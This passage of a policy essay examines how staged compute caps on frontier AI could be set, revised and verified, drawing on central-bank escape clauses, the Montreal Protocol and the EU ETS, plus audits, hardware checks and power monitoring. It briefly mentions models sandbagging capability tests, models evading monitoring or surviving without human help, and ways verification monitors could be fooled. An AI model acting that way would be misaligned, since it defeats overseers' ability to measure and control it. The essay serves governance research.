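| A model passes an agreed score on a fixed test | The test result | None, if the test procedure is fixed |
| Three of four named auditors approve | Their signatures | The auditors' assessments |
| Safeguards are "sufficient" | Nothing specific | Nearly all of it |

A regulator can remove most of the judgement from conditions based on time, compute shares and test scores by defining the terms beforehand. It must still choose the test and the passing score, but it can do so before anyone knows which company a delay would hurt most. Auditors would need companies' records to confirm compute shares, but would not have to decide whether a company had been careful enough.

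The drawback of mechanical conditions is that they measure a proxy for safety, and companies will aim for the proxy. If a high capability score triggers a tighter limit, a developer might make its model deliberately underperform on the test. AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and examining how the company trained it. A rule that allowed an increase after six months without a reported incident would be easy to apply but would reward companies for concealing incidents.

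No existing test can show, without human judgement, that a developer can control a much stronger model. A regulator that wants this condition can still limit the role of judgement by naming who will decide, what question they must answer and by what date. The last line of the illustrative schedule might then allow runs of 2 × 10^27 FLOP "from 1 January 2029 or, if later, the day on which three of four named auditors certify that the developer can detect attempts by its models to evade monitoring".

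The date would prevent developers from pressing for an early increase, and the cap still would not rise on that date without the certificate. A delay would still be news, since it would mean that at least two auditors had withheld approval. But people would know which question had caused it, and they could read the auditors' reasons instead of guessing at an official's motives.

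## Changing the schedule by rule

An auditors' certificate guards against a problem that drafters can foresee. But suppose that in 2028 someone finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute. A cap of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would then allow models far more capable than anyone intended when the cap was published. If officials have no lawful way to change the number, they will eventually ignore it. But if they may change it whenever they like, the published steps are only forecasts, and each becomes a discretionary decision again.

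### Rules with a costly exit

Economists studied the same problem in monetary policy. In 1989 Robert Flood and Peter Isard proposed that a central bank follow a simple rule in normal times and depart from it in extreme ones. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann analysed how to stop policymakers from using such an escape clause all the time. In her model, they face a penalty for departing from the rule, and the best penalty is above zero but low enough that they would still depart in an emergency.

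An invented example shows how the cost determines which shocks justify a departure. An agency has published next year's cap and then learns that a different cap would be better. Count the mistake in doublings, so that a cap four times too high or too low is wrong by two doublings. Suppose the harm from keeping a mistaken cap is 10 times the square of that number, since large mistakes do disproportionate damage. Officials who correct the cap avoid the harm but pay a cost *C*, so they depart from the schedule when

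10 × (doublings)² > *C*

The last column assumes that the mistakes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling.

| Cost of departing | Smallest mistake that justifies it | How often officials depart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Every year |
| 10 | Twofold | One year in 3 |
| 40 | Fourfold | One year in 22 |
| 90 | Eightfold | One year in 370 |

Officials also face pressure unrelated to mistakes in the cap. If pleasing a powerful company makes reopening the schedule worth an extra 15 to officials, a penalty of 10 won't stop them from reopening it every year. With a penalty of 40, they still keep to the schedule when the cap is slightly wrong, but they now depart from it when the cap is wrong by a factor of three, which happens about one year in nine. The penalty therefore has to be well above the value of an ordinary favour.

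Sometimes the government doesn't have to incur the penalty for overruling the agency. In Lohmann's model, a government delegates to a central banker who is stricter than itself, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, explains that the banker gives way just enough to make overruling not worthwhile. In the example, suppose the cap is wrong by three doublings and the government's penalty for overruling the agency is 40. The agency can move the cap by one doubling, which leaves a harm of 40, so the government has no reason to intervene. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* concludes that the banker responds proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones.

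Developers' expectations can defeat an escape clause. Suppose keeping the cap would do 30 units of harm and departing from it would do 40, so officials would keep it. If developers expect an increase and buy chips for it, keeping the cap would also leave those chips idle, which might add 15 units of harm. Officials would then raise the cap, only because developers had expected them to. An escape clause that depends on a public measurement is less vulnerable to this, because buying chips does not change the measurement.

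In a later article, Lohmann argues that the penalty for a departure comes from an audience that notices it and can respond, for example by voting a government out or moving money abroad. Voters can punish severely but rarely follow technical excuses, whereas a specialist audience can tell a justified departure from an unjustified one. From 1973 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a yearly target for the money supply and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to bankers, unions and economists who understood the reasons, and Lohmann thinks its reputation did not suffer.

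Lohmann's evidence consists of historical cases, which other theories might also explain. In AI, model evaluators, rival developers and investors could follow an explanation of why a cap had changed, though rivals and investors have money at stake. An international cap might have a weaker audience. Lohmann blames the poor record of International Monetary Fund loan conditions partly on the absence of informed people with both a stake in the outcome and the power to punish.

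### Seven rounds of changes to the Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer. The original treaty, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Each country had to freeze its consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay these limits by ten years.

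The negotiators expected to learn more, so they set rules for revising the limits. Starting in 1990, and at least every four years after that, the member countries had to assess the limits with help from expert panels convened at least a year in advance. They could then change the amounts and dates based on the assessment. The treaty's secretariat had to circulate any proposed change six months before the meeting. If the countries couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it represented at least half of all consumption. The change bound every member, including those that had voted against it, six months after they received formal notice, without needing ratification by any parliament.

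Cancelling the 50% step was harder than making other changes. It required a two-thirds majority representing two-thirds of consumption, and without such a vote the step would take effect. The procedure covered only chemicals already on the treaty's list. Adding new ones required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

The members first used the procedure in London in June 1990. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces their decision. It replaced the final 50% limit with a complete phase-out by 2000 and called for a review in 1992 to speed up the phase-out further. At that review, in Copenhagen, the members brought the phase-out forward to 1996, except for some essential uses. The table shows the CFC consumption each version allowed in industrialised countries, as a percentage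 of the 1986 level.

| From | 1987 schedule | 1990 schedule | 1992 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1993 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| January 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| January 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| January 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| January 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| January 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The London decision dropped the 20% cut due in July 1993, so its schedule would have been looser than the original for 18 months. The members apparently gave up a small early cut for much larger later ones. Companies had little time to prepare for the Copenhagen version, which governments adopted in November 1992. It entered into force for all members in September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and its 75% cut took effect in January 1994, about 13 months after the decision.

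The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) list *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* shows that members used the procedure at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Members also adopted an amendment, published by UNEP, that replaced the voting rule's consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing and other countries, so the largest users lost their extra weight.

This is the best evidence that governments can revise a staged cap repeatedly without abandoning it. However, the procedure benefited from conditions that an AI cap would lack. Chemical companies developed substitutes they could sell, and the treaty's preamble already named elimination as the ultimate objective, so members mostly disagreed about how quickly to reach it. No country expected to dominate the others by making more refrigerant. The treaty also banned imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined. With AI,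 the same two-thirds majority might vote for looser caps, and a country outvoted on something it considered vital to its security could leave.

### Europe's falling cap and the formula beside it

Since 2005 the EU Emissions Trading System has required power plants, factories and other emitters to hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they release. The cap, which is the number of new allowances each year, falls by a published percentage of a fixed baseline. The cap therefore drops by the same number of allowances every year until lawmakers change the percentage, known as the linear reduction factor.

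| Period | Yearly reduction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% | Past |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | Past |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | In force |
| 2028–2030 | 4.4% | Law, continuing after 2030 unless changed |
| 2031–2035 | 3.7% | Proposed in July 2026 |
| 2036–2040 | 1.7% | Proposed in July 2026 |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed slowing the fall of the emissions cap after lawmakers had twice sped it up. Under the proposal, the cap would fall by 27% of the baseline over the 2030s (5 × 3.7 + 5 × 1.7). Under the current reduction factor, it would fall by 44% if it did not reach zero first. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) explains that the current factor would bring the cap to zero around 2040, which is more than EU climate law requires. The Parliament Magazine's *Newsletter* calls the change a key concession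 to Europe's ailing industry. According to Dwyer's *Q&A* (2026), WWF and other analysts expect it to allow about 2 billion tonnes of extra emissions.

Both descriptions may be correct. The published schedule gave people more than four years' warning, but it did not stop them from reading the revision as a favour. The European Parliament and the member governments still have to negotiate the proposal, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026).

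A second mechanism, the Market Stability Reserve, changes the supply of allowances by formula. Companies had accumulated a surplus of 2.1 billion allowances by 2013, according to the Latvian Presidency of the EU Council, which brokered the law in 2015. The surplus kept the carbon price too low to encourage much investment. Since 2019, the Commission has counted the allowances in circulation each year and compared the total with published thresholds. It now withholds 24% of the total from auctions if the total exceeds 1,096 million. If the total is between 833 and 1,096 million, it withholds the amount above 833 million. If the total falls below 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve.

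The last two counts fell on different sides of the upper threshold.

| End of | Allowances in circulation | Calculation | Placed in the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,148,049,585 | 24% of the total | 275,531,900 |
| 2025 | 1,023,494,202 | Total minus 833 million | 190,494,202 |

EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has revealed how many carbon credits will be additionally withdrawn* gives the first total, and The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* gives the second. Anyone can calculate the last column of the table from the figures in the middle. An official could not have helped a steelmaker in 2026 by withholding fewer allowances that year.

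The two calculations give almost exactly the same answer at 1,096 million, so a small change in the count never produces a large change in supply. An earlier version withheld 24% as soon as the total passed 833 million, so one extra allowance could keep about 200 million others off the market. Lawmakers are making a similar correction to the EU's second carbon market, which will cover heating and road fuel. A provisional deal releases allowances gradually below a threshold of 260 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport*.

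Europe also replaced official discretion with a rule in one escape clause. Under the old rules, officials could choose to add allowances if, for at least six months, the price stayed above three times its average over the previous two years. The price never met that condition. S&P Global reports that legislators lowered the trigger to 2.4 times the average and made the release of 75 million allowances automatic.

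Politicians have kept the yearly formula but repeatedly changed its numbers. Mondaq's *Reforming The Market Stability Reserve* describes amendments in 2018 and 2023 and two more proposals in 2026. The latest dispute is over the existing rule that permanently cancels allowances in the reserve above 400 million. That rule has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances since 2023, according to Kefeli (2026), in *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*. In April 2026 the Commission proposed suspending cancellation indefinitely. Parliament and the governments agreed in October to raise the threshold to 700 million.

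Income Magazine's *Bruxelles-ul salută acordul politic privind consolidarea stabilității și rezilienței pe termen lung* reports that the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, presented the deal as a firm response to calls made a week earlier by member states' leaders. Parliament approved it on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. Governments still had to approve it formally, after which the new threshold would apply within days.

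The cancellation rule lasted about three years before the lawmakers who wrote it loosened it. The compromise is still far milder than the suspension the Commission wanted. Because a formula was already in law, the argument was over one number, and those who wanted to abolish the rule needed a majority to do so.

### A clause for an AI cap

A regulator could combine these features in a short clause. The example below keeps the earlier goal of letting effective compute grow fourfold a year.

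1. On 1 October each year, a government standards laboratory publishes the Training Efficiency Index. The index is the number of times less compute developers need than in January 2027 to reach a fixed set of test scores.
2. On the following 1 January, the cap becomes 5 × 10^26 FLOP × 4^*n* ÷ index, where *n* is the number of years since January 2027.
3. No yearly change may more than double the cap or cut it by more than half.
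4. In an emergency, the regulator may forbid all developers to start runs larger than a quarter of the cap. The stop expires after 90 days, and the regulator may renew it once. It must publish its reasons on the first day and cannot use the stop to raise the cap.

Suppose efficiency improves threefold in 2027, twelvefold in 2028 and threefold in 2029. For simplicity, assume that the October index captures the whole year's gain. The last column shows how much effective compute a fixed schedule would have allowed if it had been based on threefold gains every year.

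| January | Index | Cap by formula | Cap after the limit | Intended effective compute | Actual | With a fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2028 | 3 | 6.7 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^26 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2029 | 36 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 16 | 24 | 64 |
| 2030 | 108 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 64 | 64 | 256 |

The limit on changes makes the cap too loose in 2029, but the frontier is back on course a year later. Under the fixed schedule, the frontier would have been four times too far ahead. The formula corrects for this because it always uses the total gain since 2027 instead of the latest year's gain.

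The limit protects developers against a faulty measurement. If the twelvefold reading were wrong and the true gain were threefold, the formula alone would cut the 2029 cap to a quarter of its proper level. With the limit, the cap would be about three-eighths of that level. But the limit also slows the recovery. Even if the laboratory corrected its mistake the next year, the cap would not return to its proper path until January 2032.

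The limit also means that if efficiency improves more than eightfold a year, the cap falls further behind every year, because it can only halve. Some published estimates of past gains are far above eightfold. Legislators who believed those estimates would have to permit larger cuts, which would expose developers to more risk from an inaccurate measurement.

The annual review is too slow for a sudden discovery. Suppose most of the 2028 gain came from one new method in early July. A developer could apply it immediately to a run at that year's cap and reach 48 times the starting level of effective compute. The schedule was meant to allow only 4 times that level until January and 16 times afterward. The emergency stop would limit new runs to about 12 times the starting level. If renewed once, it would last 180 days, just long enough to reach the January step. If the discovery came in March, the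 stop would expire before the January step, leaving a gap in the autumn, and the regulator would have to ask legislators for more time.

Lohmann calls a provision like this one a *Sollbruchstelle*, the German engineering term for a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. The stop suspends the schedule without replacing it, and when the stop expires, the formula determines the cap again. The main burden on officials who use it is having to defend their evidence in public. That could be awkward if the evidence is the new method itself, since every developer could learn from the published details how to exceed the intended pace. The regulator might have to show the details only to named auditors and publish their verdict.

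### Where developers could game it

Developers at the cap would want a low index and could keep their best methods out of any model that the laboratory tests. If they hid half of a sixfold gain, the regulator would record a threefold gain and allow twice the effective compute it intended. The formula would remove this advantage once the method became known, but a company that hid a new method every year could keep an advantage.

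A developer that has fallen behind would want a high index, to hold back the leader. It could train a small model specifically on the reference tests and submit the result as proof of a large gain in efficiency. The laboratory could keep the questions secret and require a second developer to reproduce the gain, though this would slow the review.

The October date also gives developers three months to start large runs under the old limit when the index is going to halve the cap in January. The regulator could apply the lower cap to any run still under way on 1 January. Developers would then have to shrink any run they couldn't finish by the end of December, and large runs usually take months.

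The fixed tests will also become less useful as models approach perfect scores, and someone will have to choose new ones. That choice could decide whether the cap rises or falls, so lobbyists would concentrate on it, much as they have on the European reserve's thresholds. To make favouritism harder, a regulator could borrow from the Montreal Protocol and have an expert panel replace the tests every four years, with at least a year between each decision and its first effect on the cap.

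## Checking that the cap is kept

A formula, an emergency stop and an auditors' certificate are only useful if someone outside the company can find out how much compute it uses. At present, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November 2026, Amodei acknowledged that smaller internal research was continuing, according to UA.News. Anyone watching the company's data centres from outside would have seen chips in use whether or not it was keeping its promise.

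An audit makes a claim of compliance more informative. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70% chance that the leading developer will stay within its cap. The developer will report that it complied either way, so its own report leaves the figure at 70%. If an auditor would catch four cheats in five, a clean audit raises the figure to 92%:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

Audits also affect whether the developer cheats. In the earlier example, the leader gains 15 by exceeding its limit, and it loses 20 at the next step only if the rival finds out. If the leader gives the next step 0.9 times the weight of the present one, it keeps its promise only when the chance of detection is above 83% (15 ÷ 18). If the chance is 50%, it keeps its promise only if it would also lose a deposit of more than 12 when caught.

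### From a job log to a published percentage

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for all of its compute and let an auditor check the result. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For research, the log also includes the code and data, with links to any AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started. For customer work, the log includes the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output later feeds into training.

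The company then converts the hours into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. The conversion ratio can change the result. Suppose 100 new chips do research while 100 H100s serve customers. If each new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 71% of the company's compute, but if each counts as two, it takes 67%. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish these ratios.

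Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs. Any work that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen concede that many cases are borderline. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute it counts as something else. The company also estimates how much of its compute sits idle.

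Finally, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies them. In the proposal's example, a company that adopts pacing cuts the share of its compute that advances capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

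Each report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the true figure were 2%, a single sample would include one only 45% of the time, but a year of fortnightly samples almost certainly would. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's own description.

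Dean and Larsen worry most about capabilities work done on compute outside the company and about capabilities research that the company classifies as something else. Both can happen without anyone lying outright, because people who have to meet a target tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. They also consider deception by executives and employees who conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

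To discourage false reporting, one proposal would have frontier developers put their reports first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry real liability. The move to financial disclosures may matter a great deal. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and thezvi concludes from this that the company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real".

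### What an error of 6% would hide

Dean and Larsen think this basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could reduce the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is a prediction about a proposed system, and they don't specify in their headline claim what the 6% is a percentage of. If a company reports a 20% capabilities share, the true share could be 26% if the error is 6% of the company's total compute, but only 21.2% if it is 6% of the reported amount.

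A cautious regulator would plan for the possibility that the same error does more damage to a strict cap than to a loose one.

| Cap on the capabilities share | True share could be | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 72% | 9% |
| 20% | 26% | 30% |
| 15% | 21% | 40% |
| 5% | 11% | 120% |

The error also limits how small a useful step can be. Suppose a regulator lowers the cap from 20% to 17%, and a company ignores the change and stays at 20%. With an error of six percentage points, the company could report as little as 14% and appear to comply. The regulator would need a step of more than six points to be sure of detecting this. If honest companies' figures can also come out six points too high, the step must be more than 12 points for the regulator to distinguish a company that complied from one that did not. A reduction from 66% to 20% could therefore have at most seven detectable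 steps if errors only favour the company, or three if they go both ways.

For a cap in FLOP, the useful comparison is between a developer that waits for the next increase and one that trains at the new size early. If measurements can be wrong by a fraction *e* in either direction, the two are certain to look different only when

new cap ÷ old cap > (1 + *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

The last column shows how far apart the steps must be if the cap doubles every year.

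| Measurement error | Smallest visible increase | Shortest interval between steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 11 days |
| 6% | 13% | 2 months |
| 20% | 50% | 7 months |
| 33% | 100% | 12 months |

With a 6% error, a regulator could verify quarterly steps of 19% but not monthly steps of 6%. A cap that rose every day would still restrain developers over a year, but nobody could reliably catch a developer that ran two months ahead of schedule.

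These are worst cases. If a developer always understates its share by six points, its reports will still show a three-point cut as a three-point fall. Random errors shrink with averaging, so a typical error of six points in each fortnightly report falls to about 1.2 points over a year. Neither fact helps if a developer starts misreporting on the day a step takes effect, when it has the most to gain.

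### What inspectors must see

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) would have auditors confirm both that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Any cap requires a search for hidden chips, but how much inspectors must learn about the visible chips varies from cap to cap.

| What the cap limits | What inspectors must observe | What they can ignore |
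|---|---|---|
| A single training run | Every job that contributes to the same model, at any site | Small jobs that contribute to no large model |
| A company's total compute | The number, type and running time of its chips, including rented ones | What the chips are doing |
| A share of compute | The purpose of every job, and the total | Almost nothing |
| Deployment scale | Running models and their workload, including at partners' sites | Training |

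A limit on total compute is the least intrusive to check, because inspectors can count chips without reading any code. A limit on a share of compute requires the most information, and hidden chips distort the reported share. If a company reports that 20 of its 100 units of compute go to capabilities research but hides another 10 that do the same work, the true share is 27% (30 ÷ 110) rather than the reported 20%.

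Auditors also need wide access to check compliance with rules about which models may help with AI research. Lifland explains that auditors enforcing a delay would have to check that no internal job uses a restricted model and that the company is not getting the same help from its customers or from a competitor's model. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research in a model's activity after some trial and error.

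A regulator might therefore prefer to limit only large training runs. Lifland warns that this would create a "software overhang", in which researchers keep improving their methods and apply them all at once when the next run begins. China could steal the unused methods in the meantime. His overall argument, in which he has medium confidence, suggests that the caps that slow progress most are also among the hardest to check.

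### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who only reads logs has to trust the people who wrote them, but an evaluator who works inside the company can ask an engineer what a job was for, or hear about a cluster missing from the inventory. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Amodei wants the law to require such access.

One commentator, thezvi, judges that the access they have given so far falls short of that promise. In December, thezvi's *AI #197* described OpenAI as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". No evaluator is publicly known to have checked a compute cap.

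Restrictions on evaluators' access would matter more for some caps than for others. An evaluator who is not allowed to see a company's algorithms can still count its chips, but cannot judge whether an experiment with a new training method is really safety research.

Evaluators are also short of resources. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that fast development and sharply rising compute costs were putting pressure on the researchers who test frontier models, just as those models were becoming harder to measure. Checking how a company uses its chips probably takes less compute than testing a model for dangerous abilities, but a regulator might ask the same few organisations to do both.

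A cheaper approach is to rely on employees. AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties are harsh enough, interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice to verify how a company uses its compute. If 60 people knew about a breach and each independently had a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of discovery would be 84%, just above the 83% needed in the example. If only 20 people knew, it would be 46%. As AI agents take over more research, fewer people at a company will need to know what its chips are doing.

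### Checks built into the hardware

Rival governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors read their developers' code. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a way to check that a cap is kept while revealing much less, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. These processors could combine their records across many chips and certify that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without disclosing the exact number. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret key that the chip uses to sign these certificates.

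The same processors could enforce a limit by blocking computations that would break it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could set the rules, and that a chip would stop working unless it installed regular updates, for example every three months. Governments could load a whole schedule in advance, so that chips allowed, for example, runs of up to 10^27 FLOP until the end of 2028 and up to 2 × 10^27 from January 2029, without any official having to act on the day. But whoever controlled the updates could still rewrite the schedule, so the rules for amending it would matter just as much.

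In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was technically feasible, though early versions might be less secure and support only simpler rules. They expected American export controls to encourage development, and cited the security requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule would impose on data centres abroad. The Commerce Department withdrew that rule in May.

Even if the technology were ready, older chips would lack it. Suppose a company's computing capacity triples every year and all its new chips have the technology from January 2028. The older chips would make up a third of its capacity a year later and a ninth the year after that. But they could still perform as many operations as before, so inspectors would have to keep watching them.

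Other researchers are trying to do without trusted chips. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes isolating a data centre's computers so that all their traffic passes through the verifier's equipment. The verifier would pick outputs at random and ask the operator to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs would produce much the same result. A closer match leaves the operator less room to send out the results of secret work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, describes a system that operators could add to existing hardware. In the discussion below the draft, its author agrees with a reader that secret data centres are an important problem outside the proposal's scope.

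Electrical monitoring showed promise in a small test. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an AI chip, fitted a statistical model to the patterns of permitted activity (idling and inference), and used the model to flag anything unusual. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. Used as a continuous monitor, it also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

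The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An operator that secretly trained a model during the initial recording could also make the monitor miss later training. The monitor detects training but doesn't measure how many FLOP it uses, so it would suit a temporary pause better than a numerical cap.

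In his December review, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that the verification tools are not ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert, but Barnett likewise writes in *The Closing Window* that monitoring mechanisms must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. David thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. A milder cap that took effect soon would have to rely on counting chips and access to the companies.

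### Whether inspectors can still do this in 2030

Scheduling a step for 2030 assumes that inspectors will still be able to find the relevant chips then. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett examines how governments could lose that ability and others they would need to restrain AI. Barnett starts from the 2025 draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and identifies 15 developments that could make such a ban harder or impossible to enforce.

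| How hard it is to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new AI methods; the creation of catastrophically dangerous models, their release, or the release of models that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or new production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
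| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; companies' political influence; governments' refusal to admit inspectors; weak enforcement |

Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which makes inspection easier. But inspecting most of it is not enough if the remainder can do a dangerous amount of training. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Publishing a schedule early would therefore give dishonest governments time to hide hardware, although it would also help honest developers adjust.

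A falling cap makes this problem worse. Running continuously at full speed, 5,000 hidden H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, less than a third of a 5 × 10^26 cap in January 2027. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the regulator wants effective compute to grow only fourfold a year, the cap must fall by a third each January, to about 1.5 × 10^26 by January 2030. The hidden cluster could then exceed the cap without adding any chips. Under a rising cap, the same cluster would matter less over time.

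A breach discovered late may also be impossible to remedy. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte and that training normally creates many copies. Nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted them all, so if a developer caught exceeding its cap promised to delete the model, its competitors could not confirm that it had.

Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. That argument cannot show how urgent the problem is, since it would apply to almost any risk with an unknown threshold. It is more persuasive for cheap measures than for a strict cap. His recommendations include tracking chips, putting location checks on new ones, funding research on monitoring, and requiring developers to report their capabilities and hardware. He acknowledges that governments willing to accept much less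 certainty would have less need for such measures.

A regulator could put these measures at the start of the schedule, much as START I began with inspections of declared weapons. A schedule published in December 2026 might require a register of chips by July 2027, audited compute reports from January 2028 and the first binding cap in January 2029. The early steps would cost developers little, and outsiders could easily see whether they had been taken. If the register were late, outsiders would know at least 18 months before the first cap that the later dates were in doubt.
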